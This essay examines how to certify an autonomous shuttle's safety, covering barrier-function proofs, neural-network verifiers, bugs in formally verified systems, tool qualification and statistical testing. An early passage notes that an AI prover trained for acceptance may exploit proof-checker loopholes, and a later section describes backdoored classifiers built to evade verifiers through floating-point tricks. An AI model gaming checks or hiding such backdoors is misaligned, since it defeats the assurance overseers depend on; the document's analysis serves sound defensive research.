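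AI systems can now supply much of that help. Tegmark and Omohundro note that OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020, and that a system from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in the language Lean. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend using large AI models as assistants in engineering too, with independent checks on their output wherever someone can formally define a correct output.

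Loopholes in proof checking are a bigger problem with an AI prover, because a system trained to get its proofs accepted may find them. Lean, for instance, has a placeholder for missing proofs, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning that a carelessly written script might miss. The check therefore has to confirm that the proof is complete, uses only approved axioms, and proves the statement people agreed on rather than a weaker one.

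Engineers use "trusted base" to mean everything that must be correct for a valid certificate's claim to be true. With these precautions, the trusted base includes the specification, the assumptions, the checker, the compiler and the hardware, but not the finder.

In a recent variation on proof-carrying code, the recipient doesn't need to see the whole proof. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a condition into an expression that equals zero when the condition holds and is positive when it fails. "a = b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. So "the speed is 3 or 5" becomes (v − 3)² × (v − 5)², which is zero only at those two speeds. A short cryptographic proof then shows that the whole expression is zero. The recipient doesn't have to repeat the calculation and, in some versions, doesn't see private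 data. A shuttle manufacturer might use this method to prove a property of its software to a regulator while keeping the software secret. The cryptography would then be part of the trusted base. Gabbay's paper is an outline with small mathematical examples, so it is too early to say how well this would work for vehicle software.

### A barrier function for the shuttle

To build a barrier function, the developer needs a quantity h that is negative in every dangerous state and that the controller can always keep from falling below zero. For the shuttle, h can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

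*h = d − 0.5v − v²/2b*

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian, and v and b are the speed and the braking rate, as before. At 8 metres per second the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop, including the 4 metres it travels before its brakes act, so h is 3 metres when the pedestrian is 15 metres away. If the shuttle carries on at the same speed, h reaches zero after 0.375 seconds, which is the time limit already set for detecting a pedestrian. The controller must command full braking before then.

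We must still prove that braking from that point is enough, and the formula as written is unsuitable for this. During the half-second delay the shuttle keeps its speed and d falls to 11 metres, so the formula gives 11 − 4 − 8 = −1. The shuttle is in no danger, because it now needs only 8 of those 11 metres, but the formula still subtracts 4 metres for a delay that is over. A checker would correctly reject the formula as a barrier, although the controller is safe.

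The remedy is to keep track of r, the part of the delay still to come. It is 0.5 seconds until the software commands a stop, and then counts down to zero:

*h = d − vr − v²/2b*

The proof now goes as follows.

1. Until the command, r is 0.5 and h has the same value as before, which is 3 metres at a distance of 15.
2. During the delay, d falls at the rate v. The term vr also falls at the rate v, because the speed is constant and r loses one second per second. The two changes cancel, so h stays the same.
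3. Once the brakes act, r is zero and the speed falls at the rate b. The distance d still falls at the rate v, and v²/2b falls at the rate 2vb/2b, which is also v. Again h stays the same.
4. When the shuttle has stopped, v and r are both zero, so h equals d. The distance left is therefore whatever h was at the moment of the command. With h at 3 metres, the shuttle stops 3 metres short.

Since d never increases during the stop, a shuttle that stops short of the pedestrian was short of them throughout. The argument covers every combination of speed, distance and braking rate, which no number of test stops could do. A solver can reach the same conclusion by searching for a state in which h is at least zero and full braking makes h fall, and ordinary algebra is enough to show that no such state exists.

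The proof assumes that the pedestrian stands still. If they may walk towards the shuttle at up to w metres per second, the formula must also subtract the distance they could cover before it stops:

*h = d − vr − v²/2b − w(r + v/b)*

The shuttle takes 2.5 seconds to stop. In that time the pedestrian, moving at 1.5 metres per second, covers 3.75 metres, so h starts at −0.75, and the two would meet while the shuttle was still rolling at about 1.4 metres per second. Even if the shuttle detected the pedestrian instantly at 15 metres, it could travel at no more than about 7.7 metres per second.

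Real software also evaluates h at intervals. If it does so ten times a second, at 8 metres per second h can fall by 0.8 metres between checks, even with a stationary pedestrian. The controller must therefore brake as soon as h drops below 0.8 metres. A proof in continuous time would not reveal this, and an engineer who copied the rule "brake at zero" into the software would produce an unsafe shuttle despite the correct proof. Physical tests are needed to establish whether the brakes achieve 4 metres per second squared on a wet street.

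### Neural networks as barriers and controllers

The shuttle's barrier comes from school physics. For a vehicle with more moving parts, or one whose controller learned to steer from data, developers may be unable to write one down. They can instead train a neural network to act as h. They sample many states and adjust the network wherever it breaks one of the conditions for a barrier. Meeting the conditions at the sampled states does not prove that they hold in between, so a verifier searches the whole range for a state where they fail. Developers add any such state to the training set. The 2023 framework for synthesising certificates, described earlier, alternates between learning and checking in this way. Researchers call the result a neural barrier certificate. The procedure may never finish, even for a safe system. If it does, the verifier has checked the formula over the whole range,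 so nobody needs to know how the network arrived at it.

The difficult part is checking a claim about a network for every possible input. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The unit is linear in each case, so a verifier can choose a case for each unit and test the resulting set of linear inequalities. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rule out most of these, many at a time, by calculating limits on each unit's output.

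A short calculation can show that a combination of constraints is impossible. Suppose one case requires x to be at least 3, y to be at least x, and y to be at most 2. Adding these inequalities gives 3 ≤ 2. Farkas's lemma guarantees that for any set of linear inequalities without a solution, multiplying each inequality by a suitable number and adding the results gives a contradiction of this kind. Checking the arithmetic is easier than finding the numbers.

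Marabou, an open-source verifier for neural networks, can record these numbers for every case it rules out. Isac, Barrett and colleagues described the method in 2022. The output is a tree in which each split covers both cases of one unit and each branch ends in a contradiction. A checker confirms that no case is missing and checks the arithmetic behind each contradiction. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later wrote a checker for these trees in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved in Imandra that the checker is sound. It uses exact arithmetic, so the check has no rounding errors. If Marabou finds the property false, no proof is needed, because it returns an input that violates the property, and anyone can confirm this by running that input through the network.

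The networks in these experiments are small. Marabou's developers tested the proofs on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested other verifiers on a handwritten-digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. That classifier has roughly 4,800 units and 166,000 adjustable numbers in total, while large AI models have billions of adjustable numbers. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still described severe scaling problems in applying formal verification directly to such models.

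They also described severe specification problems. The usual property to prove about an image classifier is robustness, meaning that no small change to a given picture changes its label. Robustness is useful, but it covers only pictures close to the given one, and it helps only if the classifier labels that picture correctly. A proof that the shuttle's camera software is robust around 10,000 photographs of pedestrians would not cover a pedestrian who looks like none of them.

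One way to avoid both problems is to keep the neural network out of the part that is proved. Tegmark and Omohundro expect networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, but they think the powerful systems people eventually deploy with proofs will generally be ordinary code, a view they call controversial. A modest version of this already seems sensible for a shuttle. Calculating a stopping distance doesn't require a neural network, so the developer can prove the braking rule and let it override a learned planner.

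### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the computer in a vehicle rounds its results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. The result depends on the order of the operations, and on some machines that order can change from one run to the next.

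Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can defeat a certificate. They worked with MIPVerify, a verifier designed either to prove that a network is robust around a picture or to return a counterexample. They dimmed a picture until MIPVerify only just certified it as safe, then used MIPVerify to find the altered picture that came closest to changing the label. They made random changes to that picture's pixels, of around two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until the running network gave a different label. This succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, each tried on five standard ways of running the network.

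Jia and Rinard searched for these pictures deliberately, so their success rate does not indicate how often a shuttle would meet one by chance. A more cautious verifier, CROWN, did better. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify such borderline cases. A safety margin therefore helps, but it does not guarantee a correct result, since Jia and Rinard also obtained false proofs from CROWN when they could choose the network's weights.

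Szász and colleagues took this further by planting backdoors. They added a few units to the digit classifier that do sums like the one above, so that the network can detect what kind of arithmetic it is running on and fail only under a particular kind. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another failed on a graphics processor when given the pictures one at a time, but worked when given them ten at a time.

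The researchers then ran ten verifier configurations against four backdoors, one that responded to the precision of the arithmetic and three that responded to the order of the additions. All ten configurations missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order-based ones. That order-based backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so for now it is a theoretical threat.

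Somebody has to build such a backdoor, so an honest developer's network is unlikely to contain one by accident. The result matters more when the same supplier trains the network and provides its certificate, as might well happen when a town buys its shuttle. The supplier could be dishonest, or somebody could have tampered with the files it started from.

One way to close the gap is to make the vehicle always do its sums in the same order. A verifier can then follow that order, rounding included, and its bounds will hold for the real machine. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting the network to coarse steps so that rounding errors disappear. Both remedies tie the certificate to one way of doing the arithmetic. The certificate should therefore list the processor, the numerical library, the precision and the number of images processed at a time, and lapse when any of these changes. Otherwise,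 a mechanic who replaces the onboard computer with a faster model may void the certificate without anyone noticing.

### Bugs in the trusted base

The best evidence on how much of this is a problem in practice comes from attacks on software that other people had already proved correct.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers and are supposed to give consistent answers even when messages arrive late or machines crash. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

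| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and failed when it didn't |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool approved any program if the prover crashed |

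They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules for keeping the copies consistent. They contrast this with mature unverified systems, where protocol bugs were common. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked. But the proofs clearly didn't make the systems reliable as a whole, since nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang.

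A shuttle also has connecting code. Its proved controller calculates when to brake, but unproved code delivers the sensor readings and carries the command to the brakes. A bug in Chapar let a duplicated network message overwrite newer data with older. A similar bug in the shuttle could replace a pedestrian's current position with their position a second earlier, and a shuttle moving at 8 metres per second travels 8 metres in that time.

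The fault in IronFleet's build tool is the most alarming of the 16. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. Another program then printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, reported success and built the program. It gave no warning, and the build took about as long as usual. Anyone who relied on the tool would have received a certificate with no proof behind it. The fix was to check for the crash message first.

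The same pattern appears in compilers, which translate source code into the instructions a processor runs. A proof about the source code is of little use if the translation changes what the program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical devices, sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

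CompCert, one of the compilers tested with Csmith, came with a machine-checked proof of most of its translation steps. Csmith exposed six cases of wrong code in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. The next tool in the chain caught those. About six years of processor time found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, which the proof covered and where the other compilers had many of their bugs. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

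These studies are old and cover only four proved systems between them, and testing shows only the bugs that the testers could find. Still, the studies agree on where the faults were, which helps in deciding how to use engineers' time. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the parts where proved and unproved code meet usually come to a few hundred lines, which is a tiny fraction of the trusted base and short enough for a person to read. The researchers also wrote tests aimed at those parts, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

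Some of those tests gave the tools input they should have rejected. Before issuing any certificate, a shuttle developer could do the same by running the whole procedure on a version of the controller with the brake command removed. If that version passes, some part of the procedure is faulty. The test takes minutes, and a similar one would have caught the fault in IronFleet's build tool.

### When people may leave a tool's output unchecked

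Safety standards for aircraft and cars already let developers rely on a tool without verifying its output if they first show that the tool can be trusted. This process is called tool qualification, and the effort it requires depends on the harm an error could do.

For aircraft software, the standard DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, and its companion DO-330 sets out what the developer must do at each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. A tool's TQL depends on which criterion it meets and on how critical the software is, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where it would be minor.

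| Criterion | What the tool could do | Level A | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when developers also use its result to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A proof tool falls under criterion 2 or 3, so it never needs stricter qualification than TQL-4, even for the most critical software. The rationale is that it can miss an error but can't create one. This is sensible when the proof is one check among several, but less convincing when the developer wants the proof to replace most of the testing, because there may be nothing left to catch what the tool misses.

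The shuttle is a road vehicle, so the car standard ISO 26262 is the closer match. It assigns a tool confidence level (TCL) based on whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely it is that something else would prevent or detect the malfunction. A tool gets TCL1 and needs no qualification if its malfunctions could have neither effect or would almost certainly be prevented or detected. Otherwise, a medium chance of prevention or detection gives TCL2, and a low chance gives TCL3.

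Suppose the shuttle's verifier reports only that the controller is safe, and the developer accepts the result without checking it. The verifier could miss an error that later steps would be unlikely to reveal, so it gets TCL3. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard then favours testing the tool thoroughly or developing it under a safety standard over relying on a good record in past use. That is a great deal of work for a large program that changes every few months. For a language model it may be impossible, since nobody can specify in detail how the model should behave.

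If the verifier writes out a proof and an independent checker examines it, a false result from the verifier would almost certainly be detected. The verifier therefore drops to TCL1 and needs no qualification, however large it is and however often it changes. The checker is now the tool at TCL3, but it is a small program that seldom changes, so a few engineers can reasonably qualify it. The scripts that pass files between the two also need qualification, as the IronFleet case shows.

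This is probably the best practical argument for certificates with separate checkers. It lets a developer use an AI prover under rules written long before such provers existed. Somebody still has to judge how likely an error is to be detected, and the standard provides categories for that decision but no formula. An assessor should be especially suspicious when the prover and the checker share code, because errors in the shared part could affect both, and the claim of near-certain detection would no longer hold.

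### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

The first big public argument about a machine-checked certificate was over VIPER, a simple 32-bit microprocessor for safety-critical uses. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed it in the 1980s. The chip's promoters presented it as the first commercially available microprocessor with a design proved correct.

The designers had described the chip at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant called HOL to connect some of the more abstract levels. For the lower levels, the designers relied on hand arguments and extensive simulation. In 1989 Cohn warned against reading too much into the word "verified", because a proof can relate one description of a chip to another but not to the physical chip.

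Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sold fewer than it had hoped. In 1991 it sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the claims of proof had misled it. The dispute was over whether hand arguments and simulation could also be called proof, not over an error in Cohn's proofs. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on the question.

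In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues have read the argument, retold it, found mistakes, simplified it and used it in other work, not because it has a formal proof. They thought proofs of program correctness were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way, and concluded that such proofs could never earn the confidence that mathematical proofs earn. They added that the specification of a real system can be nearly as long and complicated as the program, so people may also not understand what has been proved.

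Small checkers are a good answer to the first part. Nobody has to read the proof if people have read the checker, and a checker of a few hundred lines gets the kind of attention that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Different people have written their own checkers for MetaMath and compared the results. Users also run popular checkers on very many proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that by 2023 MetaMath held more than 23,000 machine-checked theorems and Lean more than 100,000. The social process continues, but people now examine a program that they can read in an afternoon and use for every later proof.

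This reply does not address the second part, and the IronFleet study illustrates why that part still matters. To test the specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program, disabling its protection against carrying out a request twice. The altered program still passed verification, which they called a bug in the specification. IronFleet's developers disagreed, because they had promised linearizability and did not understand it to include that protection. They had known about the omission and later added a comment to the code to make it clear. Both groups were experts and accepted the proof, but they could settle what it was worth to a user only by talking to each other.

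Something similar might have spared Charter its lawsuit. A sales brochure for VIPER could have listed the levels of the design and the method used to connect each pair. The shuttle's certificate should carry the same kind of list, in words the town's engineer can follow. It should state which program the proof covers, what the proof assumes about brakes and pedestrians, which arithmetic it allows for, and which parts of the vehicle nobody has proved anything about.

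## Testing whether the certified model matches the real world

The shuttle's certificate comes with a list of assumptions, which someone has to check by measurement and testing. How much testing is needed depends on what the certificate claims and how much people already have good reason to believe about the vehicle.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

Computer scientists argued about the gap between proofs and machines after the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification* in 1988. Fetzer distinguished an algorithm, a logical structure, from a program, which makes a physical machine do things. A proof can establish facts about the algorithm, but the machine's behaviour is a matter of cause and effect, which people can learn only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

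Ten computer scientists replied in a letter printed as *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had described such an aim when he wrote that one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. Fetzer also restated his argument more mildly, saying that proofs can be conclusive about abstract things but not about physical ones, and that the danger lies in confusing the two.

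The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), pointing out that all applied mathematics has this gap between model and reality. A theorem about a bridge is about a model of the bridge, and it applies to the real bridge only if the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that it fits. Engineers trust a model because they understand how the real object was built, or because the model's predictions keep coming true. Three of Fetzer's other critics had argued that, for a computer's logic gates, the difference between the device and its mathematical description is too small to matter.

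Barwise's reply seems right to me only in proportion to the size of the gap, which varies a great deal.

It is much safer to apply a proof about the shuttle's software to its onboard computer than to apply a proof about its stopping distance to the road. Manufacturers build logic gates to behave like their models and seal them in packages, but a wet cobbled street is not built to match a model.

Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof that covers all its functions, still test it. They test the code that the proof takes for granted, the configurations it leaves out, the kernel's timing, and how it works with other software. They also test proved code to confirm that it does what they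 intended.

### The shuttle on a wet road

The shuttle's proof assumes that its brakes slow it at 4 metres per second squared. Suppose rain halves that figure to 2. At 8 metres per second, the shuttle travels 4 metres before the brakes act and then needs 8²/(2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop, for a total of 20 metres. Its sensors reach only 15. Even if the software detects a pedestrian as soon as they are within range, the shuttle hits them at about 4.5 metres per second, or 16 kilometres per hour.

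Every step of the proof is still correct in the rain, and a checker would still accept it. The onboard software would not detect the problem either, because it calculates the spare distance, the barrier function *h*, from the braking rate in its code. It gets 3 metres when the true value is −5.

Even on a dry road the shuttle can need all 15 metres, so any loss of grip makes it unsafe.

A few dozen stops on the town's worst surfaces would show that 4 is too high, because braking varies fairly smoothly with load, tyre wear and water. Software is less predictable. Paulson notes that an experienced motorist can take a car for a short drive and predict how it will manage a steep climb, but a car that behaved like a computer might drive beautifully and then explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Similarly, a detector that recognises a thousand pedestrians may still miss one who is carrying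 a mattress. Developers therefore have little choice but to count successes and failures when testing the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians "reliably".

### How many trials a statistical certificate needs

Suppose that each time a pedestrian is in its path, the shuttle fails to stop with probability *p*. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs a run of successes so long that it would have at most a 5 per cent chance if the rate were *p* or worse. With α standing for that 5 per cent, the number of trials is

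*n ≈ ln(1/α) / p*

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A test plan that allowed one failure would need about 47,000.

If the shuttle meets 200 people in its path every day, 30,000 encounters take 150 days. At that pace, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a failure every 50 days, which no town should accept. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in ten years, one shuttle would have to run for 30 years without a failure.

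The formula also assumes independent trials, and a large number of recordings can contain far fewer independent trials. Suppose the 30,000 encounters are video frames of 300 people, with 100 frames of each. If the software tends to detect a given person in every frame or in none, the developer has only about 300 independent trials, which support a bound of only 1 in 100.

The trials must resemble the service that the shuttle will run. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a representative sample of 30,000 encounters includes about 300 with wheelchair users, so the bound for them is 1 in 100. Matching the overall bound for that group would take 3 million ordinary encounters, or the developer could arrange 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users.

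A person or a program must also decide whether each trial succeeded. If the shuttle's own detection software determines when a pedestrian was present, the trials will leave out the pedestrians it missed.

The formula applies to one fixed version of the software. If a trial fails and the developer repairs the fault, the count starts again, unless someone can show that the repair could not have affected the earlier results. A computer can replay the recorded encounters on the new version overnight, but this is weaker evidence than fresh trials. The developers may have tuned the new version on those recordings, and a recorded pedestrian cannot react when the shuttle behaves differently.

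### One failure in a billion

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is far stricter than 1 in 10,000. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose applying the same kind of threshold to neural networks. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. Software would then test the network without access to its internal workings. Levy and Perl give the example of a threshold of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, and calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality.

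This inequality limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. It works for any independent measurements within a fixed range, including scores between 0 and 1. The price of this generality is that it takes no advantage of how little the results vary when failures are very rare. For measurements between 0 and 1 and a margin of *p*, it requires ln(1/α)/2*p*² trials, so the small number *p* enters as a square:

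| Claim | Trials with no failures | Trials with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence | About 30,000 | About 150 million |
| Below 1 in a billion, at 99% confidence | About 4.6 billion | About 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that tested a million images a second would take 77 minutes to test the 4.6 billion and about 73,000 years to test the larger number. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance and that the inequality is notoriously conservative, but they do not calculate the sample size for their own example, which is so large that the inequality is useless there.

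The second part of their method needs fewer images but stronger assumptions. It starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly, adds random disturbances such as glare or noise, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and uses it to estimate the chance that the network will choose a wrong answer. This can give a probability for an event much rarer than any in the sample, but the estimate is reliable only if the fitted curve has the right shape in the far tail, where there are no data.

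In one comparison that Levy and Perl cite, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent, while exhaustive counting gave 94.61. That is a good result for most purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system. Like a proof of robustness, the method also leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses from the start.

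Levy and Perl call for a new certificate after every material update. Repeating the tests in software costs less than repeating road trials, but each repeat must use new images. Their case study of an emergency braking camera describes the procedure but reports no measurements, so the procedure's practical value for a vehicle remains unknown.

### What road mileage can show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known calculation for road testing in 2016. According to Strigini's (2021) summary, it would take 275 million miles of driving without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle kills about one person per 100 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues,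 2019) also starts from the finding that road testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate very low accident rates.

Meeting that benchmark would show only that a system is about as safe as human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the American death rate at a little over 10 per billion miles and argue that the public will expect much better from machines. Germany now has roughly 3,200 road deaths a year, and they quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 a year from driverless cars there would be a disaster. Testing against a target a hundred times stricter than Kalra and Paddock's would take 27.5 billion miles, or 12.5 years of nonstop driving by a fleet of 10,000 vehicles.

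Companies can learn about more common events much sooner. If human drivers have a certain kind of collision once every million miles, 3 million miles without one is good evidence that a driverless fleet has fewer of them. Inferring that the fleet will also cause fewer deaths assumes that minor and fatal collisions have similar causes, but a vehicle that rarely scrapes a bumper could still fail badly in some unusual situation. The comparison with human drivers also has to use the same streets, hours and weather. In addition, a mileage total from several years of driving usually mixes many versions of the software.

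The developer of a town's shuttle learns little about a pedestrian centre in November from miles driven on another city's wide, dry roads. The shuttle will cover few miles of its own, so the developer needs some other source of confidence.

### Starting with evidence from development

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how aircraft meet a standard that testing alone could never demonstrate. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* is only about even. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours on that basis would take about 115,000 years of testing. But authorities also have evidence from the design, the analysis and the development process that the software probably contains no dangerous faults.

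If this evidence justifies 95 per cent confidence that there are none, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, conservative Bayesian inference allows *n* clean hours to support a claim about the next 10*n* hours. They combine this with a gradual introduction into service. If the first small fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and the first year's experience then supports a claim about the next.

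Most of the confidence comes from the original judgement. A system with a 95 per cent chance of being free of faults has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing, even before testing. After *n* hours without failure, the chance of another 10*n* hours without failure is at least about 96 per cent, assuming a faulty version would fail at a constant rate, whatever that rate is. The tests are still worth running because a failure would show that the judgement was wrong. But if the 95 per cent was a guess, a clean test does little to justify it.

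This is a serious difficulty for the shuttle's learned components. Confidence that conventional software has no faults depends on people understanding how it works, but a network acquires its behaviour in training. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that such components may not qualify for this kind of inference. Zhao, Salako and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), they find that the method supports feasible arguments for certain levels of required reliability and certain prior beliefs, though they say it is an open question how to combine test results with other evidence in practice.

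### A backup that may be perfect

One way to use a proof for a vehicle with learned parts is to give the vehicle a second means of stopping. Suppose a learned planner drives a shuttle, and a simple braking rule with a proof acts as a backup that can also stop it. Tests suggest that the planner fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions when the shuttle has to stop.

It would be a mistake to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs to estimate how often both will fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others. For example, both programs might fail to detect a child in a dark coat at dusk.

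Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by instead using the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Whether the backup has such a fault does not change from one demand to the next. So for given values of the two probabilities, the planner's failure on a particular demand provides no information about whether the backup has a fault, and multiplying the probabilities is legitimate. The calculation conservatively assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the planner does.

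If the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound for the whole system is

*1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000*

Testing the complete shuttle to show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands would take about 300,000 test demands without a failure, while showing the planner's 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. They developed the idea from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where one protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code and the other was hard-wired and much simpler.

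The multiplication fails if both parts rest on the same false assumption. The planner and the braking rule might both assume 4 metres per second squared, for example. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for shared faults of this kind, and treat the system as certain to fail if there is one:

*C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B*

Here *P_A* is the planner's chance of failing and *P_B* is the backup's chance of being imperfect. If *C* is 1 in 1,000, the result is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 990. The shared doubt, *C*, accounts for 99 per cent of this. Improving the proof until the backup has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect would reduce the result by about 1 per cent, while halving *C* would nearly halve it. Wet-road tests would therefore be a better use of an engineer's spare month than more work on the proof.

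The assumption that a shared error makes every demand fail is pessimistic, because the shuttle will not need its full braking power every time it rains. Even if only one demand in ten failed, *C* would still contribute 1 in 10,000, ten times as much as the planner and the backup together.

Littlewood and Rushby use a much smaller *C* in their example, 1 in 100,000, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. They justify it partly by arguing that the two channels share little apart from the critical safety requirements. That is easier to believe of a reactor, where separate instruments can measure temperature and pressure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it is hard to build a guard for a road vehicle that can perceive other road users without machine learning. If the shuttle's backup gets pedestrians' positions from the same camera software as the planner, both can fail when that software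 misses a pedestrian.

An incident in February 2005 shows how a shared mistake can get past several layers of protection. Two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and whichever was rated healthier when they compared their condition sent the commands. The computer rated healthier had a fault that stopped it from sending any. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy.

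A later result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo does not assume that an assessor's beliefs about the two parts are independent. It multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the planner fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the backup's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85 per cent sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million. That leaves a 15 per cent doubt about whether the failure rate is that low.

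### When a second argument adds little

Developers can also use a proof and a test as two arguments for the same claim about one system. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined this with a probability model of an idealised safety system. One leg of the argument was a failure-free test and the other was a proof that the system met its specification. In one reasonably plausible case, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. In others, adding a second leg that fully supported the claim reduced confidence in it.

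An invented example shows how this surprising result can happen. Of 10,000 shuttle projects, 9,000 have the right formula for safe behaviour and 1,000 have one that is too weak. In each group, one shuttle in ten is unsafe. Where the formula is right, testing catches 95 per cent of the unsafe shuttles. Where it is too weak, testing catches none, because the testers use the same formula to decide what counts as a failure. Of the 9,145 shuttles that pass, 145 are unsafe, or 1.6 per cent.

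The developers then attempt a proof. A correct formula is hard to prove, so the tool succeeds for only one safe shuttle in five, and it never succeeds for an unsafe one. It always proves a weak formula. Of the 2,620 shuttles that now have both a clean test and a proof, 100 (3.8 per cent) are unsafe. The successful proof has made it more likely that the formula is weak, and a weak formula also undermines the test.

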